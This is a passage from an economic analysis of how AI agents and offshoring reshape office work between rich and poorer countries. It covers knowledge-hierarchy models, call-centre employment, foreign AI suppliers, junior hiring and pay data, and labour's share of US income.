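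An experiment inside large companies would therefore be more useful than a bigger survey. A company could give an AI agent to randomly chosen teams, each with staff at home and abroad, and record where each team hired, what it bought from suppliers and how much it produced. Employers already run such experiments to measure productivity, as Alibaba did with its support agents. The company would need to follow the teams for a year or more, because the fall in hiring in Raymond and Dillon's study took most of a year to appear.

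## How AI changes the division of office work between countries

Raymond and Dillon could not tell whether an AI coding assistant had moved any hiring to India. Economic theory suggests the answer may depend on what the AI can do, because an AI that can do only routine work and one that can also solve hard problems would move work between countries in opposite directions. The theory starts from how firms divide easy and hard cases among people.

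### Who answers the hard questions

In a support centre, an agent answers the questions she can and passes the rest to a specialist. Law firms and software companies work in a similar way. Economists call this a knowledge hierarchy. It keeps the most knowledgeable people from spending time on routine cases.

Luis Garicano published the standard model in 2000. Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Offshoring in a Knowledge Economy*, applied it to work that crosses borders. Workers in their model face a stream of problems, and a person's skill, z, is the share of problems she can solve. A worker who gets stuck asks her manager, which here means a problem-solver rather than someone who approves holidays. Every question takes up some of the manager's time, h, even if the manager can't answer it either. A manager can therefore support

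number of workers = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

where z is the skill of the workers.

Suppose h is 0.4, so a worker who had to ask about everything would take up 40% of a manager's time. A worker who can solve half the problems takes up 20%, and the manager can support five such workers. If the workers can solve 80% of the problems, each takes up 8% of the manager's time, and the manager can support twelve or thirteen.

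The manager's skill determines what share of the team's problems get solved. If she can solve 90% of problems, 90% of the team's problems get solved, some by the workers and the rest by her. A manager who can solve every problem adds more to a team of twelve than to a team of five. The best managers therefore gain most from having the best workers, and will pay more to get them.

### What offshoring does to pay in the model

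Antràs and colleagues compare two countries before and after firms can form teams across the border. The rich country has more highly skilled people, and its most skilled people are more skilled than the poorer country's. They assume that asking a manager abroad is no harder than asking one at home. This strong assumption removes the coordination costs that earlier sections treated as the main obstacle to offshoring, but it makes it easier to see what happens when people can work with different colleagues.

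The table applies their equations to an invented case. The two countries have equal populations. Skills are spread evenly from 0% to 100% in the rich country and from 0% to 50% in the poorer one. A worker whose problems all get solved produces $100,000 a year, and h is 0.4.

| Share of problems the person can solve | Rich country before | Poorer country before | Both countries after |
|---|---|---|---|
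| None | $46,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| 25% | $56,000 | $29,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | $68,000 | $70,000 | $57,000 |
| 75% | $83,000 | nobody | $118,000 |
| All | $168,000 | nobody | $215,000 |

Offshoring raises the share of people who are managers from 19% to 46% in the rich country and lowers it from 24% to zero in the poorer one. Routine work moves abroad, and good workers in the rich country become managers who solve problems for foreign teams. As a result, someone there who can solve 75% of problems gets a large pay rise.

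The least skilled people in the rich country lose a third of their pay because they now compete with many more people like themselves. In the poorer country, ordinary workers gain because their new managers are better. The best former managers there, who can solve more than about 45% of problems, lose because more skilled foreigners can do their job. The weaker former managers earn more as workers on foreign teams than they did as managers.

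Antràs and colleagues find that the least skilled workers in the poorer country gain from offshoring when communication is easy and the two countries' skills overlap little, but lose when communication is difficult and the overlap is large. In their model, offshoring always widens pay differences among workers in the poorer country, because working under a better manager makes a worker's own skill more valuable. It also always widens the gap between high and middle earners in the rich country. Total consumption rises in both countries, although some low-skilled people always lose.

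The prediction that a poorer country might have no problem-solvers is clearly wrong for India, where multinationals have had research and design teams for more than 20 years. The prediction fails partly because the model allows only two levels in a firm. *Organizing Offshoring* (Antràs, Rossi-Hansberg and Garicano, 2008), a later paper by the same economists, emphasises middle managers in the country that receives the work. A team leader in Hyderabad who can answer most questions saves head office from answering them at a distance, so a country with many such people is more attractive to foreign firms.

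### Adding AI agents to the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a single economy of this kind. All AI agents have the same knowledge, and an autonomous agent can do either job, handling routine cases or answering other people's questions. Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as a problem-solver from that time.

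When firms offshore work to India, they gain access to people with many different levels of knowledge. AI instead adds a huge number of identical agents, so competition is fiercest for people whose level of knowledge is close to the AI's.

In the model, computing power is so plentiful that some AI agents work alone, so an agent costs exactly as much as the value of what it could produce alone. In the invented example, an agent that solves 45% of problems would cost $45,000. The next table starts from pay after offshoring and treats the two countries as one economy, which Ide and Talamàs do not do in this paper.

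| Share of problems the person can solve | Offshoring, no AI | AI that solves 45% | AI that solves 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $28,000 | $42,000 |
| 45% | $53,000 | $45,000 | $56,000 |
| 70% | $103,000 | $119,000 | $70,000 |
| All | $215,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The AI that solves 45% of problems is basic, because people with that much skill were workers before it arrived. It hurts those workers directly, since firms can replace them with AI agents. It also hurts the least skilled, because the best managers now supervise agents and leave human workers with weaker managers. The advanced AI, which solves 70% of problems, lowers the pay of problem-solvers with similar knowledge but helps the least skilled, who can now ask it questions. The most knowledgeable people gain from both kinds of AI because they can supervise large teams of agents.

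In this example, nobody in the poorer country can solve more than half the problems. Everyone there loses from the basic AI and gains from the advanced one. The basic AI also promotes the country's best workers back to problem-solvers, but their pay falls from $57,000 to $56,000. Their pay could rise if the example used different numbers.

Ide and Talamàs point out that the same AI can be basic in a rich country and advanced in a developing one. In their example without offshoring, the lowest-skilled managers can solve 81% of problems in the rich country and 38% in the developing one, so an AI that solves 45% would be basic in the rich country and advanced in the developing one. With offshoring, every manager can solve at least 54%, so the same AI is basic in both countries. A country whose workers already serve foreign clients may therefore gain less from such an AI than one whose workers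 serve local customers.

This assumes AI can work by itself. If it can only advise people, it helps the least knowledgeable most, and the most knowledgeable earn less than they would with autonomous AI. This fits the customer support studies, which tested AI assistants. Total output is higher when AI is autonomous, so there is a trade-off between output and equality.

### When AI reverses the old trade pattern

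In a later paper, *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, Ide and Talamas (2025) model an advanced economy and an emerging one. Before AI, the advanced economy sells problem-solving and the emerging economy does routine work, as in the offshoring model. They assume that AI agents can work by themselves and that all the computing power is in the advanced economy.

One study finds that basic AI reduces an advanced economy's net exports of problem-solving and may make it a net importer. According to IESE Insight, basic AI agents join an emerging economy's firms as extra workers, which frees its most capable people to solve problems. Sophisticated AI has the opposite effect because the advanced economy then has more problem-solvers, both human and AI, and they need more routine work from the emerging economy.

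The location of the computers determines which country counts as the seller. If an AI agent in a Virginia data centre handles routine claims and passes the difficult ones to an engineer in Bangalore, America exports routine work and India exports problem-solving. If a more capable agent in the same data centre answers questions from a clerk in Manila, America exports problem-solving. If that second agent runs in a Philippine data centre instead, the clerk gets the same help, but her country no longer imports it. The reversal in which country exports problem-solving therefore depends partly on how trade is recorded, though the payment for computing power is real income for whoever owns it.

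Ide and Talamas also consider restrictions on autonomous AI. A worldwide restriction shifts the benefits towards lower-skilled workers, but a ban in the emerging economy alone does little for them and harms that region's most knowledgeable people. This is probably because, under a Philippine ban, a claims clerk in Manila would still compete with the AI agents that American firms use, while a skilled engineer there could not supervise agents of her own. Ide and Talamas conclude that countries need to coordinate their rules.

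This is a useful warning for governments that hope to protect office jobs, but it depends on firms being able to move work freely between the regions. A ban could do more for workers whose customers must use a local firm, such as clerks at a bank that serves only residents.

The theory does not include a timeline, and AI may not stay basic for long. AI's scores on the Remote Labor Index jumped in about a year, which may be less time than a multinational needs to plan, open and staff an office in India. Both predictions could come true, one after the other, or AI might pass through the basic stage too quickly for trade to adjust.

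### What has happened to office jobs in India

If AI in India were mostly basic, suppliers would need fewer people for routine work and more Indians would do difficult work for foreign firms. Some recent figures fit this pattern. India's top IT firms added only 17 employees in total in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year, according to an Economic Times report cited in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026). Meanwhile, multinationals kept opening global capability centres, many of them focused on AI.

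The net figure of 17 is the difference between the number of people who joined and the number who left, so it cannot show the sharp fall in demand for entry-level staff that Ravindran and colleagues take it to indicate. A firm that hires 20,000 graduates while 20,000 other people leave has a net change of zero.

Not all the departures were of junior staff. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, said in July 2025 that it would cut about 2% of its workforce, roughly 12,000 people, mostly in middle and senior grades. In the model, an AI that replaces middle-ranking problem-solvers counts as advanced rather than basic. But TCS attributed the cuts to a mismatch between its staff's skills and its needs, not to AI, and weak spending by clients gave it another reason to save money. If most of those people left within the nine months, the combined workforce of the other large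 firms must have grown.

Oracle's job cuts are no better as a test of the theory, because the company's figure is a worldwide total and the theory is about how work is divided between countries.

The growth of capability centres has explanations other than AI. It began before ChatGPT, and some of it may come from multinationals taking over work they used to buy from suppliers such as TCS, which changes an Indian engineer's employer but not the division of work between countries. American visa limits have also pushed firms to hire abroad. Better evidence of basic AI's effect would be a change in what staff at these centres do, which headcounts do not measure. One such change would be a rising share of Indian staff who decide how to handle cases that American colleagues could not resolve.

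Graduate starting pay is also weak evidence of AI's effect. Starting salaries for ordinary recruits at the big Indian IT firms have stayed near 350,000 rupees a year, about $4,000, for more than a decade. Prices have risen a lot in that time, so real starting pay was falling long before firms had AI assistants. The most obvious explanation is that India produces far more engineering graduates than these firms need. AI may now be holding starting pay down as well, but unchanged salaries don't show whether it is.

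### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to lose jobs to AI because so many calls are routine. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Yet the Philippine industry says it added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026).

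Both figures can be true. The Philippine figure covers one country and one year, and includes accounting and other back-office work as well as calls. The fall that Revelio Labs found began in rich countries. If 60 of every 100 call-centre workers were in rich countries and 40 in poorer ones, a 15% fall in the first group and a 9% rise in the second would reduce total employment by about 5%, even as an industry like the Philippines' expanded. Companies might be using AI to answer simple calls and sending more of the rest abroad.

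Employment growth in the Philippine industry has also slowed, even according to its trade associations, which have an interest in reporting growth. An extra 60,000 people is a rise of about 3.3%, compared with around 6% a year between 2016 and 2024.

In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the people who left call-centre work went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Some may have left by choice, so this finding doesn't measure AI's effect on their pay.

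Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that cheaper service raises demand. If calls cost less, companies will offer more of them, and the industry could need as many people as before. That depends on how much human time AI removes and how strongly demand responds.

In the prices that Ravindran and colleagues collected, a human agent in India costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including the building and management, and a managed voice AI service costs 4 to 9. The midpoints of these ranges, 14 and 6.5 rupees, differ by about a factor of two, although the researchers describe the human as four to five times as expensive. Most of the figures come from vendors' price guides, and voice AI vendors have a reason to make human agents look expensive.

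If AI took over 60% of call minutes at those midpoints, the average cost of a minute would fall from 14 rupees to 9.5, about a third. People would handle only 40% of the minutes, so total call minutes would have to rise to two and a half times their old level to keep all the agents busy. Few customers will call their bank that much more often because its costs have fallen. Most people call because something has gone wrong, and better software may prevent some of those problems.

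Slok's argument is stronger where companies have avoided phone calls because of the cost. If calls became cheaper, a small online shop that answers only emails might start a phone line, and a bank might ring customers before they miss a payment. The argument is also stronger for offshoring than for AI. When an American company moves a call to Manila, the call gets cheaper but still needs a person, so any increase in calls creates jobs there. AI usually makes a call cheaper by removing the person.

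AI may also save companies less money later. Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 it will cost more than $3 to resolve a customer's problem with generative AI, which is more than it costs with many offshore agents. Gartner expects data centres to become more expensive and AI companies to stop subsidising their prices. But prices for a given level of AI performance have fallen very quickly in recent years, so the forecast seems a doubtful basis for planning. Poor service is a more immediate limit on replacing agents with AI. Some companies that did so, such as the payments firm Klarna, have brought people back.

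### When the AI supplier is abroad

A country can also lose income when AI takes over work that it never exported. If an accounting firm in São Paulo with only Brazilian clients replaces junior staff with AI agents from an American company, part of what its clients pay goes to the United States. Levy Yeyati (2026) models a whole economy of such firms in *Burning the Bridge*.

The economy in the model has exporters, local services such as the accounting firm, and work that only people can do, such as care. Exporters and local services can both buy foreign AI agents. Displaced workers compete for other jobs, which lowers wages until they reach the reservation wage, the lowest pay people will accept. After that, further displacement reduces the hours of paid work.

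At the reservation wage, extra AI use in local services lowers the country's income unless something else offsets it. Brazil has to pay for AI agents with money it earns from abroad, but an accounting firm with only Brazilian clients earns none. An exporter can use cheaper production to sell more abroad, which helps pay for its agents.

The model's equations and its figures for Brazil imply that if agents did a quarter of the tasks in local services and none in exports, production of tradable goods and services would have to grow by 12% to keep national income steady. If that production did not grow and wages were already at the floor, national income would fall by about 11%. Output per paid hour in local services would still rise by at least 41%, because firms would use far fewer hours, so a government that looked only at productivity would judge the change a success.

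Residents may still be able to buy more, even though their income falls, if AI makes accounting and other local services much cheaper. How much cheaper these services get depends on the supplier's bargaining share, the part of the saving that the AI company keeps. If a local worker costs $100 for a task, an AI agent costs $10 to run and the supplier keeps half of the $90 saving, it charges $55.

Levy Yeyati calculates how large this share has to be before more AI use is sure to reduce value added (what the country produces minus the inputs it buys). The calculation uses constant prices and starts from an economy with no AI agents.

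| | Local services | Exports and other tradables |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | about 0.15 | about 0.66 |
| Mexico | about 0.17 | about 0.45 |

A foreign agent used in a Brazilian local service therefore adds to the country's output only if it costs less than about 15% as much as a local worker. A supplier that keeps 20% of the saving will charge at least $20 for a $100 task, even if the agent costs nothing to run, which is above that limit, so value added falls. The accounting firm would still buy the agent, because it saves up to $80. In tradables the limit is about 66%, so an agent priced at $20 would raise value added.

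These thresholds come from a model and were not measured in Brazil or Mexico. Levy Yeyati took the structure of the two economies from 2014 accounts and had no data on how much firms use AI or what share suppliers keep. The thresholds apply only once wages have reached the floor, which is a large limitation because employers in most countries can still cut or freeze pay before workers give up on paid work. If everyone still has work, cheaper production raises value added and the economy adjusts through wages, which may fall. Strong competition between AI companies would keep the supplier's share low.

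India and the Philippines face a somewhat different risk, because they sell office work to the rest of the world. If AI lowers the price of a support call or a tested piece of code, they earn less from the same work and have less to spend on foreign AI. In the Brazilian version of the model, once wages are at the floor, a 1% fall in the price of all tradables lowers national income by about 2.4%. Office services are only part of what either country exports, so a fall in their price alone would do less damage.

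A country can also become dependent on its AI suppliers. Junior accountants learn by doing the work, so if AI does it for ten years, few people will be able to take over from it. The AI company can then charge more when the contract is renewed, because returning to human staff has become expensive. Each firm has little reason to prevent this, since its own trainees are a tiny part of the country's supply of accountants. In Levy Yeyati's model, the supplier cannot raise its price this way if clients can switch cheaply to a rival.

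## What the mechanisms predict for the spread of pay, and what pay data show

In a single year, a firm can offshore some jobs, eliminate some that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere, use AI to make the remaining staff more interchangeable, and stop hiring juniors. Some of these changes widen pay gaps and others narrow them. The table gives the likely effect of each on its own, based on the theory and evidence in earlier sections.

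| | Pay gaps within an occupation at home | Gaps between occupations at home | Gaps between countries | Labour's share of income at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper location | Wider | Wider if clerks' work moves, narrower if programmers' work does | Narrower | Lower |
| Rent loss | Narrower, except at the very top | Wider in the US from 1980 to 2016 | Narrower | Lower |
| Interchangeable workers | Narrower | Narrower if AI opens up well-paid jobs | Narrower | Lower or unchanged |
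| Fewer juniors | Wider in reality, narrower in the statistics | Wider if graduates crowd into lower-paid jobs | Unclear | Lower |
| **Do the predictions agree?** | No | No | Mostly | Mostly |

The predictions conflict most over pay within an occupation. Offshoring tends to widen pay gaps, because people who advise clients or manage foreign teams gain while colleagues whose tasks can be moved abroad lose. Rent loss and interchangeability narrow the gaps. A firm that does everything in the table might therefore show no change in its pay gaps, even if many of its staff are better or worse off.

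When firms hire fewer juniors, young people have to compete harder for the remaining posts, which should lower junior pay relative to senior pay. But junior salaries are usually the lowest in the data, so measured pay gaps narrow when there are fewer of them.

Labour's share of income is also a poor test. Nearly everything in the table lowers it, so a fall does not show which change is responsible.

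### How staffing changes distort pay statistics

Suppose a team has three seniors earning $160,000 each, four mid-level staff earning $110,000 and three juniors earning $70,000. The firm could stop employing juniors, or it could replace the seniors with three people abroad earning $50,000 each.

| | Original team | Without the juniors | Seniors replaced by staff abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pay at home | $113,000 | $131,000 | $93,000 |
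| Highest pay ÷ lowest pay, at home | 2.29 | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| Highest pay ÷ lowest pay, whole team | 2.29 | 1.45 | 2.2 |

Pay stays the same for everyone who remains in both cases. But average pay at home rises by 16% when the juniors go and falls by 18% when the seniors do, and both changes look like wage compression. In the offshoring case, the compression appears only because the home figures exclude the staff abroad. The pay gap across the whole team is almost as wide as before.

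Researchers can avoid some of these distortions by following the same people over time or by comparing new recruits' pay. But following people who stay in their jobs leaves out those who lost a job or never got one. Starting pay can mislead if firms become choosier, as Raymond and Dillon found with experienced engineers, because higher pay might only reflect more experience.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

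The most recent large American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at ADP's client firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by AI exposure and divides them into five groups.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6%, so there is no sign of general job loss.

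The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because young workers left or lost those jobs more often than before. Employment fell most in occupations where, according to data on the use of Anthropic's Claude, people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. The youngest workers saw no similar decline in occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work.

Offshoring could produce a similar pattern, since many jobs that suit AI also suit foreign staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at jobs that people cannot do remotely, including AI-exposed ones such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk. Young workers fell behind in the more exposed of these jobs too, so offshoring probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

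They also partly answer the objection that any hiring freeze hits the youngest age group hardest. That effect should be strongest in jobs that people enter only after university, but the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. Employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation had degrees. This adjustment removes part of AI's own effect if AI mainly replaces what people learn from textbooks, but the smaller figure is more accurate if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared.

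The timing of the decline is also disputed. The economist David Deming told NPR that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he thinks remote work is the more likely cause (Gaines 2026, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*). The decline also starts early in the payroll data. Exposed jobs for young people boomed during the pandemic, gaining 13 points relative to other jobs by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, 17 more than they had gained. Deming's explanation therefore fits the start of the fall better than its continuation to 2026. Adjusting for remote work reduces the 18-point gap only to about 15 points.

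The most serious doubt is whether the firms in the study represent the country, since they are larger than average and have more staff in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, and could have been zero. The comparable gap in the payroll data was 13.2 points. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) attributes most of the difference to education, health care and public administration, and some of it to revisions to the survey. Even so, 19% may well be too high for the United States as a whole.

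### Little change in base pay

In the same payroll records, however, base pay after inflation changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations, for both young and older workers.

As the staffing example shows, a stable average can hide changes, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, base pay grew more slowly in AI-exposed jobs at every age. Starting pay had no obvious link with exposure for young recruits, but rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older ones. These differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

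Stayers' pay grew more slowly, as we would expect if AI had weakened their bargaining position. Older recruits started on higher pay, perhaps because experience had become more valuable or because firms were hiring better-qualified people. The study cannot separate these explanations or show that AI caused either change.

Base pay also leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares. These matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs, but they can also matter in lower-paid work such as customer support. If bonuses make up 30% of a support agent's pay, and the company raises its targets so that her bonuses fall by a third, she loses 10% of her income while her base pay stays the same.

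Software developers were a slight exception. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, although the difference had shrunk by 2026. Firms may have started paying young developers better, or the mix of young developers they employed may have changed. If a firm has three juniors on $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000 and does not replace the lowest-paid one after they leave, average junior pay rises by 7% even though nobody gets a raise.

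### Danish workers who use AI

The strongest evidence of little effect on pay comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Those surveyed worked in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, customer support and software development. The paper is a new version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, with the same main result.

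One study compared the earnings of AI chatbot users with those of similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 the difference was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. There was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations studied, or among people who used chatbots every day. Rigid pay scales are not an obvious explanation, since most of these workers negotiate with their employer once a year.

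Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often to IT support or office work, and those who switched tended to enter better-paid occupations. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. This fits the idea that AI gives people access to jobs that used to need more expertise, but ambitious people may be more likely both to try new tools and to change jobs. Too few people switched to affect average pay.

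Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States. But it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces. This conflicts with the fall in junior hiring that Raymond and Dillon found among firms that bought Copilot. The results may differ because a coding assistant replaces more junior work than a general chatbot does, or because the Danish data end six months earlier.

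An American study reported by Gaines seems to support the Danish result. Ramp, a finance company, and Revelio Labs examined more than 21,000 firms and found that entry-level headcount at the firms that spent the most on AI grew 12% in the two years after they adopted it. This evidence is weaker than the Danish evidence, because a fast-growing firm is likely to hire more people and buy more software anyway.

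Comparing users with non-users also misses pay changes that affect both groups equally. Employers compete for the same accountants, so if AI makes accountants easier to replace, pay could fall at firms that use it and at firms that don't. If both groups lost 5%, the comparison would show no effect. The Danish study is therefore good evidence that using a chatbot did not change a worker's pay relative to her colleagues' in the first two years. It is much weaker evidence about pay in the whole occupation, or about the effects of the more autonomous agents that came later.

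### Why hiring may adjust before pay

Firms can stop hiring faster than they can cut the pay of existing staff. Salaries often depend on contracts or annual reviews, and people who take a pay cut may work less hard or leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this kind of slow adjustment may explain why employment changed but base pay did not.

A firm can reduce employment quickly through ordinary staff turnover, without dismissing anybody. Suppose it has 100 juniors, a quarter of them leave or win promotion each year, and it replaces only 60% of those who go. It has 90 juniors after one year and 81 after two, a fall of 19%.

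Pay falls more slowly if the firm freezes it and lets inflation reduce its value. US consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that rate, a complete freeze would take about four years to lower real pay by 8%, the fall at the largest firms in Fukui and colleagues' model of interchangeable workers.

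Slow pay adjustment doesn't explain why firms don't hire juniors at lower salaries. One possible reason is that the salary a firm could justify is lower than any a junior would accept. Suppose a junior analyst costs $70,000 a year and her work is worth just that much. AI then does 60% of it for almost nothing, and the firm has no other work for her. The remaining work is worth $28,000 a year. If she could earn $45,000 elsewhere, no salary would suit both her and the firm, so the job disappears without a pay cut showing up in the data.

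The people harmed then do not appear in payroll records. In June 2026, unemployment was 5.7% among recent graduates and 4.1% among all workers, according to Gaines. Other recent graduates may have taken jobs that pay less than the ones they trained for.

Another possibility is that AI has pushed pay up and down at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that, under Autor and Thompson's theory, this could happen if AI removed both simple and expert tasks. Average pay might then hardly move, even in the long run. To test this, researchers would need to know which tasks each occupation had lost, as well as how exposed it was to AI.

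### Labour's share of American income

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from production, according to Commerce Department data cited in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half.

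The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has its own measure of the labor share, which covers nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate for the self-employed. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (BLS, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), the lowest level since the series began in 1947. It had been 53.7% a quarter earlier and 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

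A falling share does not mean that pay is falling. On the second measure,

labour's share = hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output)

so the share falls whenever productivity and prices together grow faster than pay. In the third quarter, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% while the labour cost of each unit of output fell by 0.7%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Together these figures imply that hourly pay rose by about 2.9%, slightly faster than consumer prices. Profits rose faster still. They grew by $206 billion in the third quarter, after $384 billion in the second, according to BEA.

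Both offshoring and AI could lower labour's share of income. In a hypothetical American firm that sells $1 million of services, pays its American staff $600,000 and keeps the rest, labour's share is 60%. If the firm replaces $200,000 of that pay with a $100,000 contract in Manila, the contract counts as an import, so American income from the firm's work falls to $900,000. Staff receive $400,000 of that, or 44%. If the firm instead spends the $100,000 on an American AI company, the whole $1 million remains American income. If the AI company pays $20,000 of its fee to its own staff, workers at the two companies receive $420,000, or 42%.

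The national figures do not distinguish between these two cases, and much of the decline came before generative AI. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said the US labor share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. A news story on GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes.

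AI may have contributed to the fall in labour's share of national income in 2026, but it could have done so without replacing any workers. Companies that sell chips and computing power for AI can make large profits while office workers elsewhere keep their jobs and pay. These profits raise national income, which lowers labour's share. To find out how much AI substitution matters, researchers would have to compare labour's share in industries that use a lot of AI with its share in industries that use little, excluding the industries that supply AI.

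### Two projections of AI's effect on pay

Pay data show little so far, so some economists have modeled what may happen later. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) presents a model in which AI can do a task itself, help a person do it faster, or simplify it so that it needs less skill. Workers choose occupations and learn by doing tasks slightly too hard for them. Althoff and Reichardt used a long-running survey of Americans who were young in 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay, and had language models rate how AI could change each task.

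The 90–10 ratio measures inequality by dividing the pay of someone near the top of the pay scale by that of someone near the bottom. With moderate AI progress, this ratio falls by 24%, so a ratio of 5 would fall to 3.8. Average pay rises by 28%. Nearly all the narrowing comes from simplification, which lets less skilled people compete for jobs that used to be closed to them. Most of the rise in average pay comes from the other two changes.

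The forecast of higher average pay depends heavily on who uses AI, but the forecast of narrower pay gaps depends on it much less. The main version assumes that everyone uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt added the cost of adopting it, which they estimate is highest for less skilled workers, the ratio still fell by 15%, but average pay rose by only 0.3%.

Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, reach a milder conclusion without simplification. They assume that AI takes over part of each task, in line with published ratings of what language models can do, and that people spend the freed time on the rest of their job. What happens to a person's pay then depends partly on what she is good at:

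change in log pay = share of the job automated × (skill at remaining tasks − skill at automated task)

Two hypothetical lawyers each earn $150,000 and spend half their time drafting documents and half advising clients. One has a skill of 1.0 at drafting and 0.6 at advising, and the other has the reverse. If AI takes over all the drafting, the better drafter's log pay changes by 0.5 × (0.6 − 1.0) = −0.2, so their pay falls to about $123,000. The better adviser's pay rises to about $183,000. These figures leave out changes that affect all lawyers equally, such as lower fees.

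Two people with the same job title can fare very differently, so a pay gap can open within an occupation even if its average pay stays the same. In Freund and Mann's projection, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average and those in highly exposed ones lose. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable. Because analytical skills are more common among high earners, pay gaps across the whole economy narrow slightly. Average pay changes by no more than about 3% at any point on the pay scale.

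The fall in hiring of young graduates is compatible with both projections. A 23-year-old accountant is not near the bottom of the national pay scale, so her prospects could worsen while national pay gaps narrow. An important weakness of both models is that they assume competitive labour markets, where workers have no rents to lose and firms gain no bargaining power when staff become interchangeable. The models therefore leave out two of the four rows in the table of predictions.

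The models also leave out foreign workers. Because simplification should make offshoring easier too, some of the gains that Althoff and Reichardt project for lower-paid Americans could go to workers abroad. That would narrow pay gaps between countries, but the gap within the United States might narrow less than they expect.
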